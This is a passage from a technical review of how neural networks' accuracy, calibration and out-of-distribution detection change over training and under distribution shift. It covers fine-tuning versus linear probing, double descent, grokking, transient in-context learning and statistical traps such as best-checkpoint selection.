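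The remedy is to train the head first and then fine-tune the whole network. In the example, the head starts fine-tuning at 20/3, where the training error is already zero, so nothing changes. With imperfect features, some error would remain, but the features would need to change much less than if the head had started at zero or at random.

Kumar and colleagues tested these predictions on ten distribution shifts, using image networks with several kinds of pretraining. On average, full fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing on in-distribution data (85.1% vs. 82.9%) but less accurate on out-of-distribution data (59.3% vs. 66.2%).

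| Training data and shifted test data | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing |
|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: sketches to photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5% | 79.7% |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | 52.4% | 70.6% |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-A (natural images that fool classifiers) | 27.8% | 45.7% |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5% | 46.4% |
| Satellite images: North America to Africa and Europe | 32.0% | 36.6% |
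| Living-17: new subtypes of the same animals | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| CIFAR-10 to STL (same classes, different source) | 82.4% | 85.1% |
| Entity-30: new subtypes of the same objects | 60.7% | 63.2% |
| ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | 71.5% | 69.7% |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3% | 82.7% |

Most of the average gap comes from DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. On DomainNet, fine-tuning was also about five points worse on ID data, so that result isn't a trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy. Fine-tuning did better on the two rebuilt test sets, as the theory predicts for small shifts.

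The two-stage method had the best average accuracy on both kinds of data, 85.7% in-distribution and 68.9% out-of-distribution. It matched or beat both alternatives on nearly every shift. On Entity-30 it was 0.9 points behind linear probing, which is within the margin of error.

Two further tests support the explanation. Kumar and colleagues chose each method's stopping point and learning rate by OOD accuracy, which a developer normally couldn't do, and linear probing still had higher OOD accuracy than fine-tuning, 67.1% against 61.3%. When they repeated the Living-17 comparison with a weaker pretrained network, fine-tuning had the higher OOD accuracy, 71% against 66%, which fits the theory's condition that the pretrained features must be good.

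The direct measurement of distortion is less convincing. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. In the linear argument, features in unfamiliar directions don't move at all, but here the OOD features moved almost 90% as far as the ID features. The two-stage method moved both by about 0.001, so it preserved the pretrained features much better.

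The theory also doesn't predict that OOD accuracy will peak and then fall during fine-tuning. It predicts that fine-tuning stays behind linear probing throughout, and in the small example the OOD error shrinks until the end. For language models, Jin and colleagues (2025) link OOD changes during fine-tuning to rotations of the weight matrices' singular vectors, which are another way to measure how training alters a pretrained network.

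OOD performance can also decline when the features are frozen. Andreassen and colleagues saw effective robustness rise and fall even when they trained only the last layer. Teney and colleagues also kept the features frozen when they found the inverse pattern on Camelyon17 and in one of their two Waterbirds results. But on CivilComments, the trade-off was much larger with full fine-tuning, as expected if fine-tuning distorts the features. Distortion may therefore make a decline worse, but a decline can happen without it, because a new head can also come to rely on spurious features already present after pretraining.

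## Confidence on inputs unlike the training data

When a classifier makes more mistakes on shifted data, users can still catch some of them if its confidence also drops. Calibration is the relevant test for inputs that have a correct label, such as a blurry photograph of soup given to a food classifier. For inputs that belong to none of the classes, such as a selfie, the relevant test is out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which requires only that the classifier be less confident on selfies than on food.

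A classifier can be well calibrated on familiar inputs even if its confidence doesn't distinguish them from unfamiliar ones, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a classifier trained to identify food is also shown selfies. If its confidence is 0.90 on every picture and it identifies 90% of the food correctly, it is perfectly calibrated on food, but its confidence is useless for telling food from selfies. If its confidence is 0.99 on all food and 0.98 on all selfies, it separates them perfectly, but it is badly overconfident if only 80% of its answers about food are right.

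### Calibration when a correct label exists

Calibration error under shift can be very large, and it grows with the size of the shift. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.55 for uncorrected ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the same classes. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) measured ECE separately for right and wrong answers on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, and found that it rose with severity in both groups. For right answers, ECE is one minus the average confidence; for wrong answers, it is the average confidence. So as the images got worse, confidence fell on the right answers and rose on the wrong ones. Part of this may come from TENT, the method used, which adapts a network to the test images by making its predictions on them more confident.

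Temperature scaling does not solve the problem. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) found that corrections fitted after training work poorly under shift. For example, the earlier linear classifier had confidence 0.99 on both familiar and shifted data, but its accuracies were 90% and 70%. A temperature fitted on familiar data lowers its confidence to 0.90 on both, which leaves an ECE of 0.20 on the shifted data. A temperature that lowers its confidence to 0.70 calibrates it on the shifted data but makes it underconfident by 0.20 on familiar data.

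The same trade-off appears in real tasks. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks, using images such as wildlife photographs, mammograms and tissue slides. The shifts were natural ones, such as a new scanner or region. Improving calibration on the shifted data often worsened it on familiar data. For single models, the most effective remedy was adding a few unrelated pictures of textures to the data used to fit the calibration correction. Models that started from large pretrained networks were better calibrated on both kinds of data than models trained from scratch. The researchers kept only the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy from each from-scratch run, so their results don't show at what point in training calibration under shift was best.

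On familiar data, calibration tends to be best early in training. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed a 50-layer residual network through 200 epochs on CIFAR-10. Validation ECE fell until about epoch 60 and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. They saw the same pattern in a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 and in the language model Llama3-8B during fine-tuning on multiple-choice science questions.

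They then used the early checkpoint to train a better-calibrated model by adding two penalties to cross-entropy. One keeps the network's predictions close to those of the early checkpoint, and the other keeps them close to predictions derived from how that checkpoint's features cluster by class. The benefit depended partly on using an early checkpoint. With a late one, final ECE was 0.021 instead of 0.005 on CIFAR-10, and it was also higher on the other five datasets.

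Xie and colleagues compared only finished models on shifted data. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B on the ARC-Easy science questions and tested it on three other question sets.

| Test questions | Accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | ECE, ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy, early-checkpoint method | ECE, early-checkpoint method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (familiar) | 92.8% | 0.065 | 92.7% | 0.017 |
| SciQ | 92.4% | 0.067 | 92.2% | 0.025 |
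| ARC-Challenge | 79.8% | 0.183 | 77.6% | 0.093 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.1% | 0.254 | 73.1% | 0.125 |

If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, the ordinary model's average confidence was about 99% on ARC-Easy and 97% or 98% on CommonsenseQA, although its accuracy was 21 percentage points lower on CommonsenseQA.

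The unfamiliarity of the questions may have contributed little to the calibration error. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on ARC-Challenge itself, its ECE on those questions was 0.172, almost as high as the 0.183 it had after training on ARC-Easy. For SciQ the two figures were 0.064 and 0.067. The ordinary model was nearly certain of all its answers, so its calibration error mostly followed the difficulty of the questions, whether or not it had trained on that kind of question.

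Few studies measure calibration on shifted data at successive checkpoints, so the claim that it also worsens late in a run is partly an inference. In Şimşek and colleagues' runs, accuracy on CINIC-10 stayed at 57% from epoch 10 to epoch 100 while the network grew more confident. If its confidence also grew on the CINIC-10 images, its calibration error there must have grown by about as much. Xie and colleagues' method improves calibration on shifted data, which supports this inference but doesn't show at which epoch an ordinary run has its lowest ECE on such data.

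### How to score the detection of unfamiliar inputs

An OOD detector computes a score $S(x)$ for each input, accepts the input as familiar if the score reaches a threshold $\lambda$, and rejects it otherwise. The standard baseline score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the same quantity as the model's confidence.

The most common measure of a detector does not depend on the threshold. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one:

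$$\text{AUROC} = \mathbb{P}\bigl(S(x_{\text{in}}) > S(x_{\text{out}})\bigr)$$

Suppose that three familiar images have scores of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70, and three unfamiliar ones have 0.97, 0.60 and 0.50. The familiar image has the higher score in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78. A random score gives 0.50. Researchers also report FPR95, for which lower values are better. It is the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones.

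AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. With two classes, multiplying all logits by the same number above 1 makes every prediction more confident but keeps the order, so AUROC doesn't change. With more classes the order can change, because confidence also depends on how the remaining probability is split among the other classes. Growing logits therefore explain rising calibration error better than they explain any decline in detection.

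A classifier can be highly accurate on familiar data and still fail to detect unfamiliar inputs. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) gives a two-dimensional example with familiar classes centred at (−10, −10) and (−2, −2) and unfamiliar points around (6.5, 6.5). A linear classifier separates the two classes perfectly, and its confidence grows with distance from the boundary. The unfamiliar points all lie farther from the boundary than any familiar point, so they all get higher confidence, and the AUROC for detecting them is zero. A score based on distance to the nearest training example gets an AUROC of 1.00 here, but only 0.325 on a second example where maximum softmax probability (MSP) gets 1.00.

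Results on real images are also mixed. In the same work, MSP on a CIFAR-10 classifier had an AUROC of 0.95 when the unfamiliar images were house numbers (the SVHN dataset) and 0.74 when they were celebrities' faces. Any claim that detection improved or declined during training should therefore specify which unfamiliar data was used.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee good detection of unfamiliar inputs either. In Xie and colleagues' comparison, a training loss that limits the gaps between logits lowered ECE on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, from 0.055 to 0.014, but the AUROC for recognizing CIFAR-10 images as unfamiliar fell from 0.850 to 0.816. Their own method improved both measures, cutting ECE on CIFAR-10 from 0.034 to 0.005 but raising AUROC by an average of only 0.013 over four pairs of datasets.

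### Detection over the course of training

In *Unleashing Mask*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained networks on CIFAR-10 over several runs and tracked how well they could detect unfamiliar images from three other sets. They used the energy score, $\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$, which is high when at least one logit is large. FPR95, the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar when 95% of familiar images are accepted, was lowest around epoch 60 and then rose, even though test accuracy was still rising and test loss still falling. Between epochs 60 and 100, the network became more confident on both familiar and unfamiliar images, and the two sets of scores overlapped more.

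They attribute the decline to atypical training images. At epoch 60 the network still misclassified some images that look unusual for their class. To classify these correctly, it had to treat a wider variety of features as evidence for each class, and an unfamiliar image is more likely to have some of those features. This differs from ordinary overfitting because learning the atypical images still improved performance on the CIFAR-10 test set.

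Zhu and colleagues also report that some intermediate checkpoints did better than the final one with other architectures, learning-rate schedules and training sets. This is partly guaranteed, because the best of many checkpoints can never be worse than the last one on the same test data, and random fluctuations alone would usually make it look better. The curves from repeated runs are stronger evidence, since they show detection worsening on three datasets over the same period.

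To recover the lost ability to detect unfamiliar inputs, they fine-tuned finished networks to partly undo their fit to the training data. They first disabled a small random share of a network's weights and measured how much its training loss rose. Then they tuned the intact network until its training loss reached that level. On CIFAR-10, this improved FPR95 from 42.7% to 33.3% but reduced accuracy from 94.0% to 92.8%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell much further, from 74.9% to 64.6%, while FPR95 improved by only about four points and AUROC did not improve. A variant avoids the loss of accuracy by keeping the original weights for classification and using a pruned copy for detection.

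In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, stopping training at the best accuracy lowered FPR95 only slightly, to 37.8% from 38.3% for the final network, while the tuned network reached 33.7%. Stronger weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, made detection worse.

Tajwar and colleagues found a similar decline with longer training. They trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 for 50, 75, 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 epochs, three networks for each length, and tested how well the networks detected SVHN images. Accuracy rose with every increase in length, but AUROC seemed to drop beyond 200 epochs. Each network completed its own full learning-rate schedule, so the shorter runs' better detection was not due to an unfinished schedule, as it could be at a mid-run checkpoint. The evidence is limited because AUROC varied much more between networks than accuracy did,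 and Tajwar and colleagues present this as one example from a set of experiments.

Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022) provide broader evidence from text classifiers in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*. They fine-tuned the pretrained language models BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa on each of four tasks, such as judging film reviews or sorting questions by topic, using three random seeds. They then tested checkpoints from 1,000 to 20,000 steps on text from other datasets. The classifiers had converged by 3,000 steps and validation loss had not risen by 20,000, but longer training still made it harder to detect the unfamiliar text for nearly every combination of model and detection score. FPR95 worsened more than AUROC.

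The exception was the Mahalanobis score on RoBERTa. This score measures how far an input's hidden state lies from the average for its predicted class, adjusted for how the training examples spread around that average. Colombo and colleagues also tested their own score, which uses the hidden states of all layers. Both scores use the logits only to determine the predicted class, yet they too generally got worse with longer training. Growing logits cannot explain that, so fine-tuning must also have changed the hidden states in a way that made unfamiliar text harder to distinguish.

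Montazeran and Köthe (2025), in *OOD Detection with immature Models*, report a related result for generative models, which learn the distribution of images without any classes. Models stopped early mostly matched or beat fully trained ones at telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones. The score used for this was based on the size of the gradient that an image produces. Further training made the scores of the two groups overlap when the training images were simple. It kept widening the gap when they were complex, but the early models already separated the groups well enough. This support is only indirect, because neither the models nor the score involves a classifier's confidence.

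Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022) report a less pessimistic result in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*. They trained four networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, saved each one every ten epochs and tested three detectors, including MSP. AUROC rose almost linearly with accuracy when the unfamiliar images came from Tiny ImageNet. The trend was less clear for SVHN and absent for random noise.

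This conflicts with the other studies less than it seems to. Zhu and colleagues also found that detection improved up to epoch 60, and a plot that includes poorly trained early checkpoints will mostly show that improvement. The studies disagree about the last stage of training, when accuracy hardly changes. Henriksson and colleagues found that networks at this stage with accuracies within a tenth of a point of each other could differ in AUROC by up to 0.10 on Tiny ImageNet and 0.20 on SVHN. With that much variation, a late decline in one network would be easy to miss in results pooled over architectures and detectors.

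### Do more accurate classifiers detect better?

Many researchers expect more accurate classifiers to be better at detecting inputs unlike their training data. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) trace this belief to several earlier comparisons of trained networks, including those by Vaze and colleagues and by Galil and colleagues.

There is a simple reason to expect it. Classifiers tend to be less confident on the familiar images they get wrong, so a detector is more likely to confuse those images with unfamiliar ones. Let $a$ be accuracy on familiar data, and let $A_{\text{right}}$ and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ be the AUROC when the familiar images include only those the classifier gets right or only those it gets wrong. Then

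$$\text{AUROC} = a\,A_{\text{right}} + (1-a)\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

If $A_{\text{right}}$ is 0.95 and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is 0.60, raising accuracy from 80% to 90% raises AUROC from 0.880 to 0.915. Late in a run, accuracy may rise by only one point, which adds just 0.0035, and a fall in $A_{\text{right}}$ slightly larger than that is enough to make detection worse. Higher accuracy can therefore help detection across models that differ widely in accuracy, and early in a run, while further training of an already accurate network harms it.

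Zhu and colleagues make the same distinction between comparing models and comparing stages of one model. Their results for two architectures on CIFAR-10 illustrate it:

| Network | Version | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-101 | Finished | 94.0% | 0.921 | 42.7% |
| DenseNet-101 | Tuned back | 92.8% | 0.937 | 33.3% |
| Wide ResNet-40-4 | Finished | 93.9% | 0.877 | 58.5% |
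| Wide ResNet-40-4 | Tuned back | 92.7% | 0.917 | 40.4% |

Within each architecture, the less accurate version is better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, although the tuned networks only approximate an earlier stage of training. Of the two finished networks, the more accurate one detects them better, but this is weak evidence about the effect of accuracy. Their accuracies differ by 0.15 points, less than the variation between runs of the Wide ResNet, so some other difference between the architectures probably explains the large gap in detection.

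Krumpl and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the architecture fixed. They collected 56 networks, all 50-layer residual networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes, and applied 21 detectors to each. The eight sets of unfamiliar inputs ranged from objects similar to ImageNet's classes to handwritten digits and synthetic images.

Average AUROC rose with accuracy until accuracy was near 76.19%, the level the standard recipe reaches, and then fell slightly. The Spearman correlation between the two, which compares rank orders, was 0.38 up to that point, −0.08 above it, and 0.04 over all networks. The decline is very weak, since a correlation of −0.08 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ranks. Krumpl and colleagues report it as highly significant, but a correlation this small would not be significant with only 56 networks. The significance presumably comes from counting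 thousands of combinations of network, detector and test set, which are not independent.

This is good evidence against assuming that a more accurate network will be better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, at least above the standard accuracy. It is weaker evidence that higher accuracy harms detection. The decline was pronounced for some detectors, negligible for others and absent for one. Krumpl and colleagues link the decline to strong regularization and augmentation, such as training on blends of two images. These techniques raise accuracy but compress the network's features and narrow the range of its highest logits, so familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap more. Many detectors also seem to work better on networks trained with the standard recipe.

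The rise and fall looks like the curve that Zhu and colleagues found during training, but each point here is a finished network, so it doesn't show that a single run behaves this way. Most of the networks below the standard accuracy are there because their developers trained them to resist adversarial images, which lowers ordinary accuracy, not because they stopped training early. A network trained with the standard recipe never goes through an adversarially trained stage, and training it longer doesn't turn it into one trained on blended images. Some of the newer recipes do train for longer, but they also change the augmentation and regularization, so the effect of the extra epochs can't be isolated.

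## Curves that change direction during training

A non-monotonic trajectory is a curve that changes direction at least once during training. For example, the ability of Zhu and colleagues' networks to detect unfamiliar images peaked around epoch 60. Fine-tuned language models can also show early peaks and dips in performance. As with divergence, anyone claiming a reversal has to specify which quantity reverses.

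| Case | Performance over training | Quantity that reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from examples in the prompt, in small transformers | Improves, then worsens | Accuracy when the labels change |
| Small regression model, slightly unusual inputs | Worsens, then recovers | Test error |
| Double descent | Improves, worsens, improves | Test error |
| Grokking | Improves after a long delay | Test loss, but not accuracy |

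### Double descent

In epoch-wise double descent, test error falls, rises and then falls again as training continues. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained 18-layer residual networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 for up to 4,000 epochs. They gave 20% of the training images a random wrong label, which stayed the same throughout the run, and measured test error against the correct labels.

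How test error changed during training depended on the network's size. In wide networks, test error fell, rose as training error approached zero, and then fell again. Medium-sized networks could only just fit the training set by the end of training, and their test error fell and then rose. Small networks never fitted the training set, and their test error kept falling.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this with effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly. For a procedure $T$, a data distribution $D$ and a small tolerance $\varepsilon$,

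$$\text{EMC}_{D,\varepsilon}(T) = \max\left\{ n : \mathbb{E}_{S \sim D^n}\left[\text{Error}_S(T(S))\right] \le \varepsilon \right\}$$

where $S$ is a training set of $n$ examples. Training for longer counts as a different procedure with a higher complexity. Suppose there are 50,000 training images, and a wide network could fit 5,000 of them after 20 epochs, 50,000 after 200 and many more after 2,000. The hypothesis is that added complexity lowers test error early and late in this run but may raise it in the middle, where complexity is close to the size of the training set. A network that can barely fit the data has almost no freedom in how it does so, and accommodating the wrong labels spoils its other answers. With capacity to spare, it can absorb them with less damage.

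This hypothesis is hard to refute, because it leaves the width of the middle region unspecified and the tolerance of 0.1 was a rule of thumb. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) offers a different explanation, in which the network learns different parts of the problem at different speeds and overfits each at a different time. Suppose one part contributes 10, 3, 8 and 8 points of test error at epochs 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and a slower part contributes 10, 9, 8 and 3. The total falls from 20 points to 12, rises to 16, then falls to 11, which is a double descent. This can happen even in a network with fewer parameters than training examples.

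Label noise affects double descent in practice as well as in theory. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) averaged test error over ten seeds at noise levels from 0 to 10%. Without noise, error fell throughout training at every width. With 2.5% noise, a small peak appeared, but it was no larger than the usual jitter between epochs. At some intermediate noise levels, error was lowest at the end of training. With 10% noise, wide networks had a strong peak in error, and the minimum before the peak was lower than the one after it, so a second descent alone is not enough reason to train to the end.

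Double descent also depends on network size. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) tested convolutional networks with 20% noise and found it only above a certain width. In narrower networks, test error had still not come back down after 4,000 epochs.

Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) studied what happens to wrong labels inside the network in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*. They trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% label noise. The largest, with seven layers, learned only the correctly labelled images for the first 100 epochs. It then began to fit the wrong labels, and test loss rose until about epoch 7,000 before falling again.

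In the later layers, images with wrong labels came to produce different activity from correctly labelled images of the same class. Test images that the network classified correctly produced activity similar to that of the correctly labelled group. This could explain how a network memorizes wrong labels without applying them to new images, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the five-layer network separated the two groups about as well and had no second descent.

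Kubo and colleagues consider their three networks consistent with the large, medium and small regimes described in 2019, but the match is poor. In the 2019 work, medium networks got worse and small ones kept improving, whereas Kubo and colleagues found that test loss rose in their smallest network but not in their medium one.

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) trace one published double descent to an unusual training recipe that degraded the network's features and misaligned its last layer. In *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) found a double descent in calibration error too, but across model sizes, not over training time.

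### Grokking

Grokking is a long delay between fitting the training data and succeeding on held-out data. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn the arithmetic from the equations alone. They trained it on half of all possible equations and tested it on the rest.

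Training accuracy was close to 100% before step 1,000. Validation accuracy improved very little until step 100,000 and approached 100% only near step 1,000,000. Validation accuracy did not reverse direction, but validation loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 and then fell. Accuracy was near chance for most of the increase in loss, so the increase probably reflects growing confidence in wrong answers. A network that divided its probability evenly among the 97 answers would have a loss of $\ln 97$, or 4.6, while one that gave each correct answer a probability of 0.0001 would have a loss of 9.2.

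The delay depends strongly on the amount of training data. On another task, combining permutations of five objects, removing one percentage point of the equations lengthened the median time to generalize by 40 to 50% when the training set held around 25 to 30% of all possible equations. At that rate, cutting the training set from 30% to 25% would make generalization take five to eight times as long. With much more data, training and validation accuracy rose together.

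Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explain the delay by the size of the weights. Plotted against weight size, training loss is shaped like an L, high for small weights and flat beyond some point, while test loss is shaped like a U. A network that starts with large weights therefore soon fits the training data while its test loss is still high. Weight decay then slowly shrinks the weights until test loss is low. They used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to remove it from arithmetic tasks.

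If weight decay of strength $\lambda$ shrinks the weights by a fixed fraction at each step, the delay should be

$$T_{\text{grok}} - T_{\text{mem}} \approx \frac{C}{\lambda}\,\ln\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_{\text{post}}}$$

where $V_{\text{mem}}$ and $V_{\text{post}}$ measure the size of the weights when the network has memorized the training data and after it generalizes, and $C$ is a constant. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) tested this formula with ten seeds at each setting.

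| Weight decay | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that generalized | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Average step | – | 12,700 | 4,900 | 3,150 | 2,100 | 43,667 | – |

Between 0.1 and 1.0, stronger weight decay reliably shortened the delay. The estimate of $C$ fell from 625 to 434 over this range, so the formula is only approximately right. The formula also doesn't describe what happens when weight decay is too strong. The failures at a weight decay of 0.01 may only mean that the runs were too short, since Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run.

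Grokking can occur without weight decay. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) proves this for a simplified model, with explicit conditions and a formula for the length of the plateau. In that model, regularization can change the delay or stop the network from reaching a given test performance.

Chou and colleagues tested whether the network learns anything useful during the plateau. They measured how well the features alone, without the last layer, separated the classes. For example, they projected the features onto fewer and fewer random dimensions until a linear classifier could no longer tell the classes apart. On modular addition, permutations and a parity task, the features improved gradually long before accuracy jumped, so learning was less sudden than the jump made it look. The last layer had fitted itself to the training examples too early to use the improved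 features.

They reached a different conclusion about Liu and colleagues' grokking experiment on handwritten digits. The unusual training setup damaged the features early in the run, and part of the delayed improvement was recovery from this damage.

Test accuracy can also fall after grokking. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a three-layer network on a subset of MNIST for ten million steps without weight decay. Test accuracy peaked at about one million steps, then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. They describe this as a collapse to chance, but guessing among ten digits would give 10%.

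*Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) also reports a late decline in a small transformer on modular addition and in a GPT-2-style model that combined pairs of facts. On the digits, adding weight decay made the decline smaller. Prakash and Martin could detect the decline without any data by shuffling each layer's weights and looking for eigenvalues too large for a random matrix, which appeared only during the late decline.

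The three tasks together are stronger evidence than the digits alone, because the digit experiment follows one whose results Chou and colleagues attribute to its training setup. All three runs continued long after the model first generalized, so they are weak evidence about training runs of ordinary length.

### In-context learning that fades

In-context learning is a network's ability to pick up a task from examples in the input, without changing its weights. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) showed that a network can acquire this ability and then lose it. Each input contained eight labelled pictures of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth for the network to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either copy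 the label from the matching examples or remember it from training.

Two tests showed which strategy a network relied on. In the first, the input had four examples of each of two characters, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random, so remembering training labels didn't help and guessing gave 50% accuracy. In the second, the characters kept their training labels, but none of the eight examples matched the ninth picture, which the network had to label, so only remembering training labels could help. Both tests differ from the training data, and the first also changes the rule for labelling.

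Accuracy on the relabelled test, which measures in-context learning, rose and then declined in training runs of up to 50 million steps. Accuracy on the memory test slowly increased and training loss kept falling, so neither revealed the decline. An earlier experiment with the same settings had stopped at 500,000 steps, before the peak, so in-context learning appeared permanent.

Singh and colleagues used only two seeds per setting, but they saw the decline across network depths and datasets, including one made from a language model's token embeddings. The decline was gentler with more classes. Penalizing large weights seemed to prevent it, at least up to a point. They suggest that the two strategies compete inside the network, which eventually comes to rely on memory.

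*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) revises that explanation. In-context learning competes with the strategy that replaces it, which relies on labels stored in the weights, but the two also help each other develop. A small mathematical model with both competition and cooperation reproduces the rise and fall. A change to the training data, based on this model, prevented the fall. When the examples in the context matched the picture to be labelled, the stored labels lost their long-run advantage, and in-context learning persisted.

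### Dips and late gains on shifted data

The experiments on double descent and grokking used held-out data that matched the training distribution, except for the wrong labels in the training set. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tested a small model of about 50,000 parameters on inputs of unusual size throughout training. The model saw pairs of inputs and outputs from a random linear rule and had to predict the next output. Each input coordinate had a variance of 1 during training and $g$ in the shifted tests.

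Between steps 1,000 and 4,000, the model's outputs on shifted inputs shrank towards zero, which is the best guess for a model that ignores the examples. What happened next depended on $g$:

- Up to about 3, performance recovered by step 23,000, and there was no later decline.
- From about 3 to 32, it recovered by step 23,000 but got worse again between steps 75,000 and 130,000.
- Above about 32, it did not recover, and it got worse in the later period.

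One run can therefore produce all of these shapes under a single kind of shift. Typical input size grows with the square root of $g$, so the middle group's inputs were only about 1.8 to 5.6 times their normal size. Performance on typical inputs kept improving, with no late decline. Performance also kept improving after step 23,000 on unusual rules, as opposed to unusual inputs.

Hoogland and colleagues found that many weights in the final normalization layer went to zero during the late decline, so the model's output depended on only a few dimensions. They do not show that this caused the decline, and they present the model as a case study rather than as evidence of a general pattern.

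Training for longer can also help on shifted data after in-distribution accuracy has stopped improving. Sakai, Sunagawa and colleagues call this late stopping in *Three approaches to facilitate invariant neurons and generalization to out-of-distribution orientations* (2022). They trained an 18-layer residual network on digits, toy vehicles, computer-generated cars and household objects. Every class and every position, orientation or lighting condition appeared in training, but some combinations of class and condition appeared only in the shifted test.

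ID accuracy converged within 100 epochs, but OOD accuracy often kept rising slowly, and training for 1,000 epochs raised it by up to 22.2 points over the 100-epoch baseline. The gains on toy vehicles were relatively small. Sakai and colleagues ran five trials with different random combinations, so a lucky split is unlikely to explain the results. They used OOD accuracy in a separate trial to choose the learning rate, which a developer without shifted test data could not do.

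One proposed explanation for the gains is that some neurons respond to an object in the same way under every condition. Across all the datasets and methods tested, a score for such neurons had a correlation of 0.89 with OOD accuracy. But more varied training data raises both the score and the accuracy, so the correlation overstates how much the neurons alone explain.

The benefit of late stopping seems to contradict the results on Camelyon17, where Teney and colleagues found that OOD accuracy fell with more epochs. The kind of shift may explain the difference. When combinations of object and orientation are missing from the training data, there is not necessarily a spurious feature for the network to learn, so continued training is less likely to reduce OOD accuracy.

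### How false reversals arise

All-or-nothing metrics can make a small change look large. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model gets each step right independently, and only a fully correct answer counts. If accuracy per step goes from 90% to 95% and then to 93%, the score goes from 35% to 60% and then to 48%. The two-point drop in accuracy per step is real, but it appears as a drop of about 12 points in the score.

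Strict scoring, which counts incorrectly formatted answers as wrong, can also make a skill appear to dip when it never got worse. Suppose a model uses the required format in 98%, 72% and 97% of its answers at three checkpoints, and 60%, 65% and 68% of those correctly formatted answers are right. Its overall score is then 59%, 47% and 66%, although it may have improved steadily at the task. Scoring format and content separately would show that the dip came from formatting.

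The learning-rate schedule can also make a curve change direction, as it did in Guo and colleagues' CIFAR-100 run. If a schedule repeatedly raises and lowers the rate, accuracy may dip at each increase. Researchers can separate this effect from a lasting change by continuing training from several checkpoints, lowering the learning rate to zero in each run, and comparing the final models. Double descent is unlikely to be caused by the schedule, because Nakkiran and colleagues found it with several schedules and optimizers.

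Sakai and colleagues found that OOD accuracy in some networks oscillated during training partly because of batch normalization, which rescales a layer's activity using a running average over recent training batches. The default setting averages over roughly the last 100 steps, and a shorter average reduced the oscillation and often raised accuracy. With widely spaced checkpoints, such an oscillation could easily be mistaken for a single peak or dip.

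Chance fluctuations are hard to recognize with only a few seeds. Averaging the curves of several runs helps, but only if researchers average them at the same training steps. If they instead align each run at its own best checkpoint, the average will peak there even when the curves are pure noise.

The most common trap may be choosing the best of many noisy checkpoints. Suppose that a model's true accuracy stays at 50% throughout training, and researchers test 20 checkpoints on 198 questions each. The standard error of one score is

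$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{198}} = 0.036$$

or 3.6 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best checkpoint will score about 6.6 points too high. The curve will seem to peak at 56.6% and then fall, although nothing has changed.

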